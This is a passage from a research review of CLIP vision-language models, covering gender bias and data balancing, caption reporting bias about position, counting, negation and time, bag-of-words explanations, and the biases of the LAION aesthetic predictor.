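Retraining models on altered data gives stronger evidence. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *CLIP the Bias* (2024), training more than 150 models on image-text pairs from WebLI, the company's own web collection. Software inferred gender and occupation from both the picture and the text. An algorithm then dropped about 10 percent of the pairs so that women and men were equally common and the listed occupations were no longer associated with either gender.

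A second version also removed the link between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases, which the team calls proxies. Without this change, CLIP might still connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data.

The team measured two kinds of bias. The first is a general preference for "man" over "woman" on ImageNet pictures, most of which give no reason to choose either. Balancing the data reduced this preference, and including proxies often reduced it further. Using balanced data for only the last 10 percent of training had a large effect.

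The second, the link between gender and particular occupations, was harder to reduce. Balancing the data helped, but including proxies made the result worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The order of training made no difference here. The result depended on how long the model had trained on balanced data in total, so training on it briefly at the end does little.

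In a larger test, the team trained two SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, with and without balancing. They showed each model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
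|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (whole scenes, not just faces) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69 percent of the time. After balancing, it still did so about 65 percent of the time. The balanced set was the version with proxies, so the simpler version might have done better on this test.

Balancing did little harm in other respects. The smaller CLIP models still told women from men as well as before. They classified pictures somewhat better but matched pictures with captions less well, because many of the dropped pairs showed people. In the larger test, balancing slightly improved both abilities.

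These experiments show that the choice of training pairs causes some of the bias. They don't show whether the captions or the pictures are responsible, since dropping a pair removes both. The bias that remained may come from indirect links, like the one between pilots and machines. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that such links also cause the part of CLIP's bias that their counts don't account for.

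Correcting a finished model for one bias may also worsen another. Hamidieh and colleagues examined DebiasCLIP, a CLIP model that other researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. Of the four models they tested, it had the least gender bias but the most racial bias, and it associated "terrorist" with Middle Eastern men more strongly than OpenAI's original model did. They attribute the greater racial bias to the correction. But DebiasCLIP and the original also use different versions of the network, so some of the difference may predate the correction.

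### What larger systems inherit

A biased text encoder can affect an image generator even when the generator's training pictures are balanced. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, trained a generator from scratch on balanced pictures for "nurse", "philosopher" and "person". The text embeddings they used placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". Most of the generated nurses were women and most of the philosophers were men, while "person" produced a roughly even mix. The experiment was small, with only three prompts, but it separates the effect of the text from that of the pictures.

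Bias is harder to predict in systems that answer questions or write captions. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) built such systems on 29 CLIP models and tested whether each system's bias was linked to that of its CLIP model. They found no consistent pattern across 28 combinations of measures and traits. The encoders' outputs had become more alike once the team adapted them to the same language model, which probably removed many of the original differences. CLIP may still contribute to bias in these systems, because a bias common to all 29 models wouldn't show up in a comparison between them.

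## What caption writers leave out: position, number, negation and time

When people leave a White man's race out of a caption because it seems normal, they are following a wider habit of mentioning what they think readers want to know and skipping what is obvious, dull or hard to check. Researchers call the gap between what is true and what people bother to say "reporting bias". For example, "people murder" is more common in ordinary text than "people breathe", because readers already know that people breathe.

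In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in image captions. They point out that someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. They predicted that captions would rarely state where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before and after.

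### Why nobody writes "no parrots"

Their prediction comes from the conversational maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. Cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds to believe (quality), stick to the point (relevance) and avoid ambiguity (manner). Caption writers often don't know who will read the caption or why, so they have little besides these maxims to guide them.

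Caption writers have several reasons to avoid negation. "There are no parrots" is true of a photograph of a dog and a cat, but so is "there are no teapots", and neither tells the reader much. Mentioning parrots would also suggest that somebody had expected some, and negative sentences take people longer to process.

Most people would write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", which makes one animal seem more important than the other and could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. People do state positions when one thing is small and easy to move, but they nearly always describe where the small thing is relative to the larger one. "A poster above a bed" is far more natural than "a bed under a poster".

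Caption writers mostly leave out number and time because including them isn't worth the effort. To write "six cats" instead of "a group of cats", the writer has to count them, and readers rarely care how many there are. If a boy is throwing a ball, everyone knows that it will come down again, and the writer may not know what he did beforehand.

People do mention what is missing when they have a definite purpose. *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,118 images with captions that describe only what is missing. The captions are about hazards, such as an angle grinder without a guard or a worker without a face shield, rather than trivial absences like that of a basketball. Unlike a shop selling angle grinders, a safety inspector would write captions like these.

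### How often captions mention these things

To test the prediction, Kamath and colleagues searched training captions for a short list of words. For position they used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of"; for time, "before" and "after"; for counting, the numbers two to ten in words or digits; and for negation, "not" and "n't". Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25". The team therefore read 100 matches of each kind in each collection and estimated how many described something visible in the picture. These are percentages of captions:

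| Training text | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, any match | 0.3 | 8.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| LAION-2B, estimated true use | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO, estimated true use | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, estimated true use | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo, estimated true use | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

COCO's captions come from paid annotators. Molmo is an open chatbot that accepts images, and much of its training text comes from people who described pictures aloud. Even these more careful descriptions hardly ever mention time.

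The figures for LAION are rough. The team sampled captions to check for synonyms it had missed, but its list still leaves out "behind", "without" and "no", so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. They would have to be many times higher to match the word "black" alone, which appears in 3.2 percent of LAION's captions.

A tenth of a percent of LAION-2B is more than 2 million captions. But like the rarely mentioned property in the toy example, a phrase that rare barely affects the contrastive loss. Knowing whether a caption contains it provides at most 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with 0.20 bits for "black".

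Colour words are also easier to learn from, as Kamath and colleagues note, because black shoes and a black horse share a visible property. The word "before" has no such property in common across images, since a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam.

### Four tests

The team then adapted four existing benchmarks. In each, a model has to choose the right description of a picture:

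- **Position:** 412 photographs of two household objects, with "on", "under", "left of" and "right of" as the choices.
- **Counting:** 507 pictures of two to ten objects, with captions such as "3 light bulbs".
- **Negation:** 800 cropped objects and four captions of the form "a photo of a door that is not striped". Three of the captions deny something that is true of the object.
- **Time:** 200 pictures, each with one caption that places it before an event and one that places it after.

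Expert annotators got everything right. These are some of the models' scores, in percent:

| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 with translated captions | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
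| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

Although ViT-H/14 is a large model, it scored about the same as chance on position and far below chance on negation, because it ignores the word "not". For an image of a white wooden door, it gives high scores to "not white" and "not wooden" and a low score to "not striped", the only correct caption. Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP's score on negated attributes is roughly 100 minus its score on recognising the same attributes, as would be expected if "not" had no effect. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports a similar weakness with faces, where CLIP had to choose between captions such as "wearing glasses" and "not wearing glasses".

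Counting is the exception and, as the theory predicts, it is also the kind of information that LAION's captions include most often. But the counting pictures came from LAION, so the OpenCLIP models may have trained on some of them. Four skills are also too few to establish a correlation.

Comparing chatbots is even riskier. Molmo's training text mentions numbers more often than LLaVA's, and Molmo counts better, but the two differ in many other ways. Molmo also trained on object coordinates, which the word counts don't include. And captions can't explain why LLaVA-1.5's score on position rose from 37.6 to 61.7 percent when its language model grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, because the training recipe was the same.

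### More data, bigger models and other languages

Collecting more captions doesn't change how people write them, so Kamath and colleagues expected scale to help little. They tested 32 OpenCLIP models of various sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. The models had seen between 3 and 34 billion examples. They then fitted curves to show how the error rate changed with compute.

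As scale increases, error falls steeply on ImageNet but not at all on position or time, although the points for position are so scattered that no curve fits them well. Error on negation barely changes from around 87 percent. Counting improves, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. The paper acknowledges that such extrapolations can fail, and a skill could in principle appear at a scale nobody has tried.

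These curves are good evidence against waiting for larger CLIP models to solve the problem, but weaker evidence that captions cause it. All 32 models were trained on the same kind of caption with the same loss, so a flaw in either would produce the same flat curves.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether captions from other languages supply what English ones omit. They used a ViT-B/32 model trained with added web captions translated into English, an addition that had earlier improved CLIP's classification. The model did worse than the ordinary version on position, counting and time. It did slightly better on negation, but still well below chance. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit these things, but one model is limited evidence for such a broad claim. The 20-point drop in counting may partly reflect the ordinary model's familiarity with LAION's pictures.

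### Asking people to say more

If writers leave things out because nobody asked, then asking should help. Kamath and colleagues took 100 COCO photographs and had paid participants caption them under four sets of instructions: COCO's own, those behind LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, and a new set that requested all four kinds of information. Every caption had to contain at least eight words. The team then read the captions and counted how many really included each kind:

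| Instructions | Position | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| Molmo | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| New | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The pictures are the same in every row, so the differences come from the instructions. COCO's instructions forbid describing what might have happened in the past or future, so they are an unfair baseline for time. LLaVA's and Molmo's instructions have no such rule, but writers who followed them mentioned time no more often.

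LLaVA's and Molmo's instructions ask for the number and position of objects. Captions written to them mentioned both more often, with little change in how often they mentioned negation and time. Instructions that asked for all four produced slightly fewer mentions of position and number than Molmo's did, perhaps because writers had more to fit in.

When the team repeated COCO's instructions for 50 of the pictures but required captions of at least 50 words, mentions of position and number roughly doubled, but none of the captions contained negation or time.

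This is the paper's best evidence for reporting bias, because it shows that people can describe absence and time and do so when asked. It doesn't show whether a model would learn from such captions, and the team didn't have the budget to build a training set large enough to find out.

Instead, they ran a smaller experiment on counting, in which they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, including 9,000 counting questions from the TallyQA dataset. This brought the share of counting examples to 39 percent, the same as their instructions had produced. They trained a control model on the same number of ordinary LLaVA examples, about 7 percent of which involved counting.

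The score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent with the extra counting examples and to 50.7 percent without them. The difference between the two fine-tuned models is about 19 of the 507 pictures. It is in the expected direction, but the paper's main results list the unmodified model at 48.9 percent rather than 49.8, so a difference of about one point may not be meaningful. TallyQA also consists of questions and answers, and LLaVA learns by producing text, so the experiment shows that practice at counting helps a chatbot count but provides little evidence of how CLIP would respond to captions with numbers in them.

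### The bag-of-words explanation

An older explanation attributes the problem to the training task. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) argued that CLIP treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. In its more than 50,000 test cases, a model has to tell "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse", or a black jacket and blue sky from a blue jacket and black sky. CLIP was right 63 percent of the time on relations and 62 percent on attributes, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

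To find out why, they scrambled the word order of detailed captions and tested how well models could match them with photographs, a standard task. Most models lost only a little accuracy, and the same was true when the team cut the pictures into strips or squares and shuffled the pieces. If scrambled captions are nearly as easy to match as intact ones, a model can succeed at matching without learning word order, and the contrastive loss requires only matching. A batch that contains a picture of a horse eating grass is unlikely to contain another horse, so the model can usually pick the right caption without knowing which is eating the other.

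*SuperCLIP* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how rarely a batch requires finer distinctions. Among 10 million DataComp captions, 219 mention both a bear and a river, but only two of those also include "inside" or "outside". At that rate, such a caption would appear about once in every 150 batches of 32,768, and two with opposite meanings would almost never appear in the same batch.

Negation fits the contrastive loss especially badly. As *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) points out, "an image without a turtle" correctly matches just one image in a batch only if all the others contain turtles.

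### Changing the loss, and changing the captions

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the loss is at fault, changing it should help even with the same captions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with harder alternatives in each batch: similar-looking pictures and false captions made by swapping words. Accuracy rose from 63 to 81 percent on relations and from 62 to 71 percent on attributes, with no substantial drop in performance on ordinary tasks.

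Part of that gain may come from familiarity. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* compared the attribute test with COCO, the usual source of data for this kind of fine-tuning. COCO contained 79.8 percent of the combinations in the correct captions, against 41.8 percent of those in the swapped ones, so a model could often choose correctly by preferring the combination it had seen before. In a separate test with artificial data, accuracy fell steadily as the combinations became less familiar.

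Zhao and colleagues kept DataComp's captions and added a second task to CLIP's training, in which the model predicts from the image alone which words appear in the caption. ImageNet accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in short training runs and by 1 point in a long one. The captions evidently contained information that the contrastive loss had not used. But the added task ignores word order too, so it can hardly teach a model to tell a cat left of a dog from a dog left of a cat.

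The most direct evidence that the training loss is at fault comes from Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. In tests on artificial scenes with two objects of different colours, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 56 percent of the time. Yet a linear classifier could identify each object's colour with 96 percent accuracy from the image embedding and 100 percent from the text embedding. Both embeddings contained information about which colour went with which object, but comparing them made little use of it. A linear adjustment to the text embeddings recovered part of the missing ability without retraining either encoder.

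By contrast, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, kept the contrastive loss and changed the data. They trained small CLIP models on artificial pictures of two digits that varied in colour, size, rotation and other attributes. The "realistic" captions were as incomplete as those of 100 web images the team had examined. They often left out one digit, gave few details and tended to mention whatever was most prominent. The "ideal" captions described both digits with a moderate number of details.

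| Captions | Batch size | Embedding size | Colour | Size | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 50.9 |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 |

The scores show how often a model preferred the correct caption to one with that property swapped between the digits, so guessing would score 50. With ideal captions, even the small model did well on these three properties. With realistic captions, a much larger batch and model improved the rotation score but barely changed the colour score, and adding deliberately difficult false captions was not enough either.

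Accuracy fell again once captions listed more than about three and a half properties per object, because a model can identify the picture from such a long list without knowing which property belongs to which object.

Gurung and colleagues' results show that the contrastive loss can teach these distinctions if the captions make them necessary, which rules out the simplest version of the bag-of-words account. But their data are digits on a black background, and they tested properties of objects, not absence or time.

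The two accounts overlap. A contrastive model can ignore a detail whenever it can find the right caption without it, and reporting bias means it usually can. Kamath and colleagues make a similar point in their appendix. They note that when captions do mention position or number, they tend to name the most prominent things in the picture first, and those are enough to find the match. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem in terms of the image encoder, which doesn't receive the caption and so has to represent whatever captions usually mention, mostly objects.

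The evidence supports both accounts for the link between colours and objects. Better captions can teach it, but CLIP's embeddings already contain more information about it than matching uses. For negation and time, the omission account is better supported, because the words are so rare in LAION that a model would have few examples to learn from, whatever its training loss.

### Position, counting and negation in late 2026

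The commercial models in Kamath and colleagues' tests date from 2024, and today's are far better. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 questions that people find easy to 18 current models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73 percent came from errors of visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 percent and miscounting for 23 percent. (Another model sorted the errors, and a second one arrived at nearly the same share for perception.)

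Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, and 58 percent of them include a picture, so these shares don't describe everyday use. They grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and counted a set as solved only if a model was right every time. Letting models reason for longer raised the share of sets solved by 13.1 points on average for spatial questions but by only 1.9 for counting. More than half of the counting failures were near misses, such as being off by one. A model that had never learned what numbers mean wouldn't come so close, so this looks more like imprecise vision than like CLIP's failure to register "not".

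On harder tests, models fail many questions that people can answer. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), Su, Lin and colleagues collected 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, and removed those that were easy for models. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 percent of the remaining questions within three tries, but only 27.5 percent of the counting questions. On *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting regions and shapes, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. Both models now have successors.

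Recent evidence on negation is more limited. Kelly and colleagues include only 12 questions about things that didn't happen or don't exist, and longer reasoning helped considerably with those. Jiang and colleagues report that current models struggle to list the safety equipment missing from a scene, which is harder than recognising that a door isn't striped.

It is unclear how much of this comes from captions, because the leading companies don't publish their training data and their models learn from a great deal besides captioned images. Even for small open chatbots, *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves open why they have trouble with negation. Possible causes include too few negated sentences in the training data and the way attention spreads the effect of "not" through a sentence.

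## Aesthetic scores built on CLIP

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, built in 2022 by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, is one of the most widely used measures of how good a picture looks. It gets all its information about the picture from CLIP, even though people rarely mention in a caption whether a photograph is good. The predictor helped to choose the training images for the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and researchers also use it to grade generated pictures.

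### From an embedding to a score

The predictor estimates how much people would say they like a picture, on a scale from 1 to 10. As Schuhmann explains in *LAION-Aesthetics* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 first turns the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. A small network then turns the embedding into a score. Training adjusts only the small network, to bring its scores close to people's ratings.

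The small network has five layers, but IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows that the nonlinear steps that normally come between layers are switched off. Without them, five layers can do no more than a single weighted sum:

$$\text{score}=w^{\top}x+b$$

Here $x$ is the picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, $w$ is a list of 768 weights and $b$ is a constant. CLIP uses the same kind of product to compare a picture with a caption, so the predictor works much as if it compared every picture with one imaginary caption, whose embedding comes from people's ratings instead of from words. Two pictures with the same CLIP embedding get the same score, however different they look to a person.

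Schuhmann also tried networks with nonlinear steps. Some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he preferred how the simpler one ranked LAION's pictures.

He then scored the 2.37 billion LAION-5B pictures that have English captions. About 1.2 billion scored 4.5 or more, 600 million scored 5 or more, and 12 million scored 6 or more. About 625,000, or one in 3,800, scored 6.5 or more. Stable Diffusion's developers trained its first version on the 600 million pictures that scored 5 or more, and Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, was fine-tuned on the same subset.

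The predictor is still in use. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.aesthetic*, part of the documentation for its data-curation software, lists it as a tool for assessing images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers that use it to grade generated images, including one that reports the share of images scoring above 6.5.

### Which pictures score highly

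Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor, starting with the captions of the 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5. They used pointwise mutual information to find which words for groups of people were unusually common among the pictures at 6.5 or above. Applied to a term $t$ and the set of top pictures $H$, the measure comes to

$$\text{PMI}(t,H)=\log\frac{p(t\mid H)}{p(t)}$$

where $p(t\mid H)$ is the share of the top pictures' captions that contain the term and $p(t)$ is the share of all 1.2 billion captions that do.

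"Woman" or "women" had the highest value of any term and appeared in 15,706 of the top pictures' captions. Terms for men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims were less common in those captions than expected, while terms for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common.

Some of these results rest on very few captions. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) both had a value of −0.95, which means they were 39 percent as common as expected if the logarithm is natural, or 52 percent if it is base 2. But "white" appeared in 9,617 of the top captions, while "Latino" appeared in 26, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in 9. Terms for Asian and African people had higher values than terms for Europeans, though this may partly be because people seldom mention whiteness in a caption.

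Counting captions also can't show whether the predictor responds to the women or to something else in their pictures, such as flattering light. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) came closer to showing this by editing 100 photographs of faces, one attribute at a time. The predictor's score tended to rise with blond hair (a correlation of 0.37) and earrings (0.34) and to fall with a moustache (−0.31). The researchers see no clear pattern in its preferences, but the results for earrings and moustaches are consistent with the audit. So is the finding by Krea, a company that makes image generators, that the predictor is highly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds and soft textures (quoted in *the rise of opinionated models*, 2025).

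Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, among them 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of them. None of the 177 came from the departments of Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman art, or from the department that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

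Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze", which judges art by white, Western tastes. They also acknowledge that the predictor may simply favour flat pictures over objects, and this seems to affect their results a lot. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost identical to the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, 4.29, despite its prestige in the West. Comparing only paintings from different cultures would be a fairer test of cultural bias.

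The second art collection, WikiArt, comes closer to that. It contains 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s:

| Genre or style | Median score | Works at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.97 | 539 of 4,602 |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 646 of 13,060 |
| Realism | 5.87 | 634 of 10,733 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 of 2,235 |
| Nude paintings | 5.45 | 3 of 1,923 |
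| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0 of 2,782 |

Of 384 works by Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two painters of French city scenes, 376 reached an aesthetic score of 6.5. One of 762 works by Picasso did, and none by Dalí or Warhol.

The preference for recognisable scenes over abstraction is the audit's best-supported result. Taylor and colleagues' suggestion that the score measures photorealism has less support, because Impressionist paintings scored as well as Realist ones and woodblock prints don't look much like photographs. The low scores for nudes also complicate their description of a "male gaze", which is based on the captions that mention women.

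### Whose ratings these are

To find out where this taste came from, Taylor and colleagues pieced together the predictor's history from public documents, including an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains how he made it. The ratings came from three sources:

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 255,530 contest photographs | 146,372 AI-generated images | 26,730 images from LAION-5B |
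| Average ratings per picture | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Users of dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| What the rating measures | How good the picture is for its contest's theme | How good the picture is | How good the picture is |

(Schuhmann's own announcement gives 15,000 for the logos.)

The raters were a narrow group. Of the 50 most active reviewers on the contest site, 41 give a location, and Buschek and Thorp found that 95 percent of those 41 are in the United States, Canada or Europe. In the dataset of AI-generated images, fifty people gave 87.4 percent of the ratings, and the documentation warns of "nerdy" and "esoteric" tastes.

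Schuhmann included each dataset once because he liked the results best that way. So the training target for a contest photograph is usually an average of about 200 votes, while the target for an AI-generated image is typically one person's rating.

The scores also mean different things. Contest voters judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, and the AVA paper found that themes with negative emotions, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. A model that treats those scores as absolute can learn to give frightening pictures low scores, even if they are excellent examples of what the contest asked for. The paper also found that the photographs voters disagreed about most were often unconventional, but an average score can't distinguish a picture that divides people from one that everybody finds mediocre.

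### Where captions come in

The predictor's scores reflect these ratings, because its own training used no captions. If it scores city streets higher than Cubism, the first explanation to check is the preferences of contest photographers and AI enthusiasts.

Captions influence aesthetic scores indirectly, through CLIP's embedding. CLIP learned this embedding by matching pictures to captions, and the weighted sum can only use differences between pictures that the embedding preserves. Researchers could measure this influence by fitting a weighted sum to the same ratings using an encoder trained without captions. Preferences that remained would probably come from the raters or the rated pictures.

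Captions also determined which pictures were eligible. LAION had already dropped pairs whose caption and picture matched poorly, and the subset used to train Stable Diffusion includes only pictures with English captions. Pictures with captions in other languages were no worse by LAION's measure, since about 45 percent of them scored above 5, compared with 43 percent of those with English captions. LAION published these figures for the first version of its predictor, which used about 4,000 rated images. The English-only rule excluded more than 950 million pictures that this version had scored above 5.

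### Can captions teach CLIP what a good picture is?

People do sometimes write "beautiful sunset" or "stunning portrait" in a caption, and CLIP could learn from this which pictures tend to attract praise. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, tested CLIP's judgement of quality without training it on any ratings. They compared each picture with two texts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo.", and combined the similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$ into a score between 0 and 1:

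$$\bar s=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

Using both texts matters because "good photo" alone is ambiguous, and an image's similarity to it depends on many things besides quality. The scores had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 with human ratings on three sets of photographs (1 would mean that CLIP and people ranked the photographs identically). On one of these sets, KonIQ-10k, CLIP reached 0.70, while models trained on such ratings reached about 0.92. BRISQUE, an older measure based on the statistics of natural images, did as well as CLIP on that set (0.71) but worse on the other two.

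CLIP's scores depend heavily on how the prompts are worded. On KonIQ-10k, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.54 when the prompts contrasted "high quality" with "low quality". These tests also mostly cover blur, noise and other technical faults, which are not the same as ugliness.

Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho (2022) tested beauty more directly in *CLIP knows image aesthetics*, using AVA's contest photographs. They tried every pairing of 27 words of praise with 12 of criticism in the phrase "a … picture". The best pair for ranking photographs was "outstanding" and "horrible", which had a correlation of 0.44 with people's average ratings. The best pair for sorting photographs into good and bad was right 72.5 percent of the time, barely better than calling every photograph good (70.3 percent). Adding possible subjects to the text, as in "an outstanding picture of a dog", raised the correlation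 to 0.54.

CLIP must have learned these links from its training text, because nothing else connects its words with pictures. But they needn't come from captions that praise or criticise a photograph. "Horrible" could match pictures of unpleasant things, which people tend to rate lower. Hentschel and colleagues also picked the best words using AVA's own ratings, so the test wasn't entirely free of training.

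They then fitted a weighted sum to several frozen encoders, much as Schuhmann did. All four below have the same basic architecture, ResNet-50:

| Training data | Training text | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million images | Category labels | 0.55 |
| CC12M, 12 million images | Captions | 0.62 |
| YFCC-15M, 15 million images | Captions | 0.66 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, 400 million images | Captions | 0.67 |

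Captions beat category labels even with a similar number of images, so CLIP's advantage doesn't come only from its huge training set. Hentschel and colleagues attribute the advantage to the richness of language. However, the images differ between rows, and the gap may reflect a weakness of labels more than a strength of captions. Training a network to recognise a dog in any light tends to make it ignore the light, which matters a great deal to a photographer.

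In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) removed both problems by comparing encoders with the same architectures, trained on the same 15 million images. CLIP was trained with captions, SimCLR without any text, and SLIP with both methods at once. They used each encoder's output to predict how beautiful people found 900 pictures, each rated by at least 100 people. CLIP explained only about 1 percentage point more of the explainable variation in ratings than SimCLR, a difference that was not statistically significant. SLIP explained 6.7 points more than SimCLR, a statistically significant difference.

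An encoder trained only on images can apparently learn most of what it needs to predict average beauty ratings. Adding captions to that training improves the predictions, but the study doesn't show whether the gain comes from praise in the captions or from better recognition of what is in the picture. OpenAI's CLIP models did even better, explaining 80.5 to 87 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 74.6 percent for the best image-only model, but they were also trained on different images.

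Training on text that is explicitly about quality does seem to help. *VILA* (2023) describes a model trained on photographs paired with users' comments, which commonly include remarks such as "love the soft focus". On KonIQ-10k, the model outperformed a version of CLIP whose prompts Wang and colleagues had tuned on ratings, and the paper attributes this to the comments. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the comments.

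A newer comparison, *XPASS-Vis* (2026), again found that CLIP's features predicted average ratings far better than ImageNet's, and again attributed the advantage to language. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of three commercial models that judged the pictures without any examples, did worse than either set of features. None of these studies tested the role of language directly by deleting words such as "beautiful" and "ugly" from a set of captions, retraining CLIP on the same pictures, and measuring how much worse it predicted ratings.

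### One score or several

The case for a single score starts with cost. Replicate's *LAION-Aesthetics_Predictor V1*, a hosted copy of the first version, costs about $0.00048 per picture, and nobody could pay people to look through 2.37 billion pictures. Average taste is also stable enough to measure. In Conwell and colleagues' data, the reliability of the average ratings between two halves of the raters was 0.988. (With so many raters, averages can be this stable even if individuals often disagree.)

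Defenders can also argue that filtering gives users pictures they prefer. According to Buschek and Thorp, Midjourney fine-tuned its model to make its output more appealing. LAION considers pictures that score below 5 of limited use for training image generators, but it based that judgment on looking at samples. Better evidence would come from training one generator with the filter and another without it, then asking users to choose between their pictures.

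Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that a generator may reasonably follow general taste by default, but object when that taste overrides what a user asks for. Many developers now train generators with reward models, which learn from people's choices between images. In one example, the prompt was for a poorly lit, noisy, low-quality picture. The reward model HPSv3 gave a score of 0.17 to a picture that followed the prompt and 11.56 to a more conventional one that didn't. It gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI images get 10 to 15.

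Replacing the LAION predictor with a newer judge doesn't solve the problem, because each judge seems to have its own bias. In Mannering and colleagues' tests, an attractive face was the attribute most strongly correlated with a high score for four of five reward models (0.49 to 0.68), but it wasn't among the LAION predictor's top five. *AesBiasBench* (2025) found that the default judgements of 17 of 19 multimodal models aligned most closely with women's preferences.

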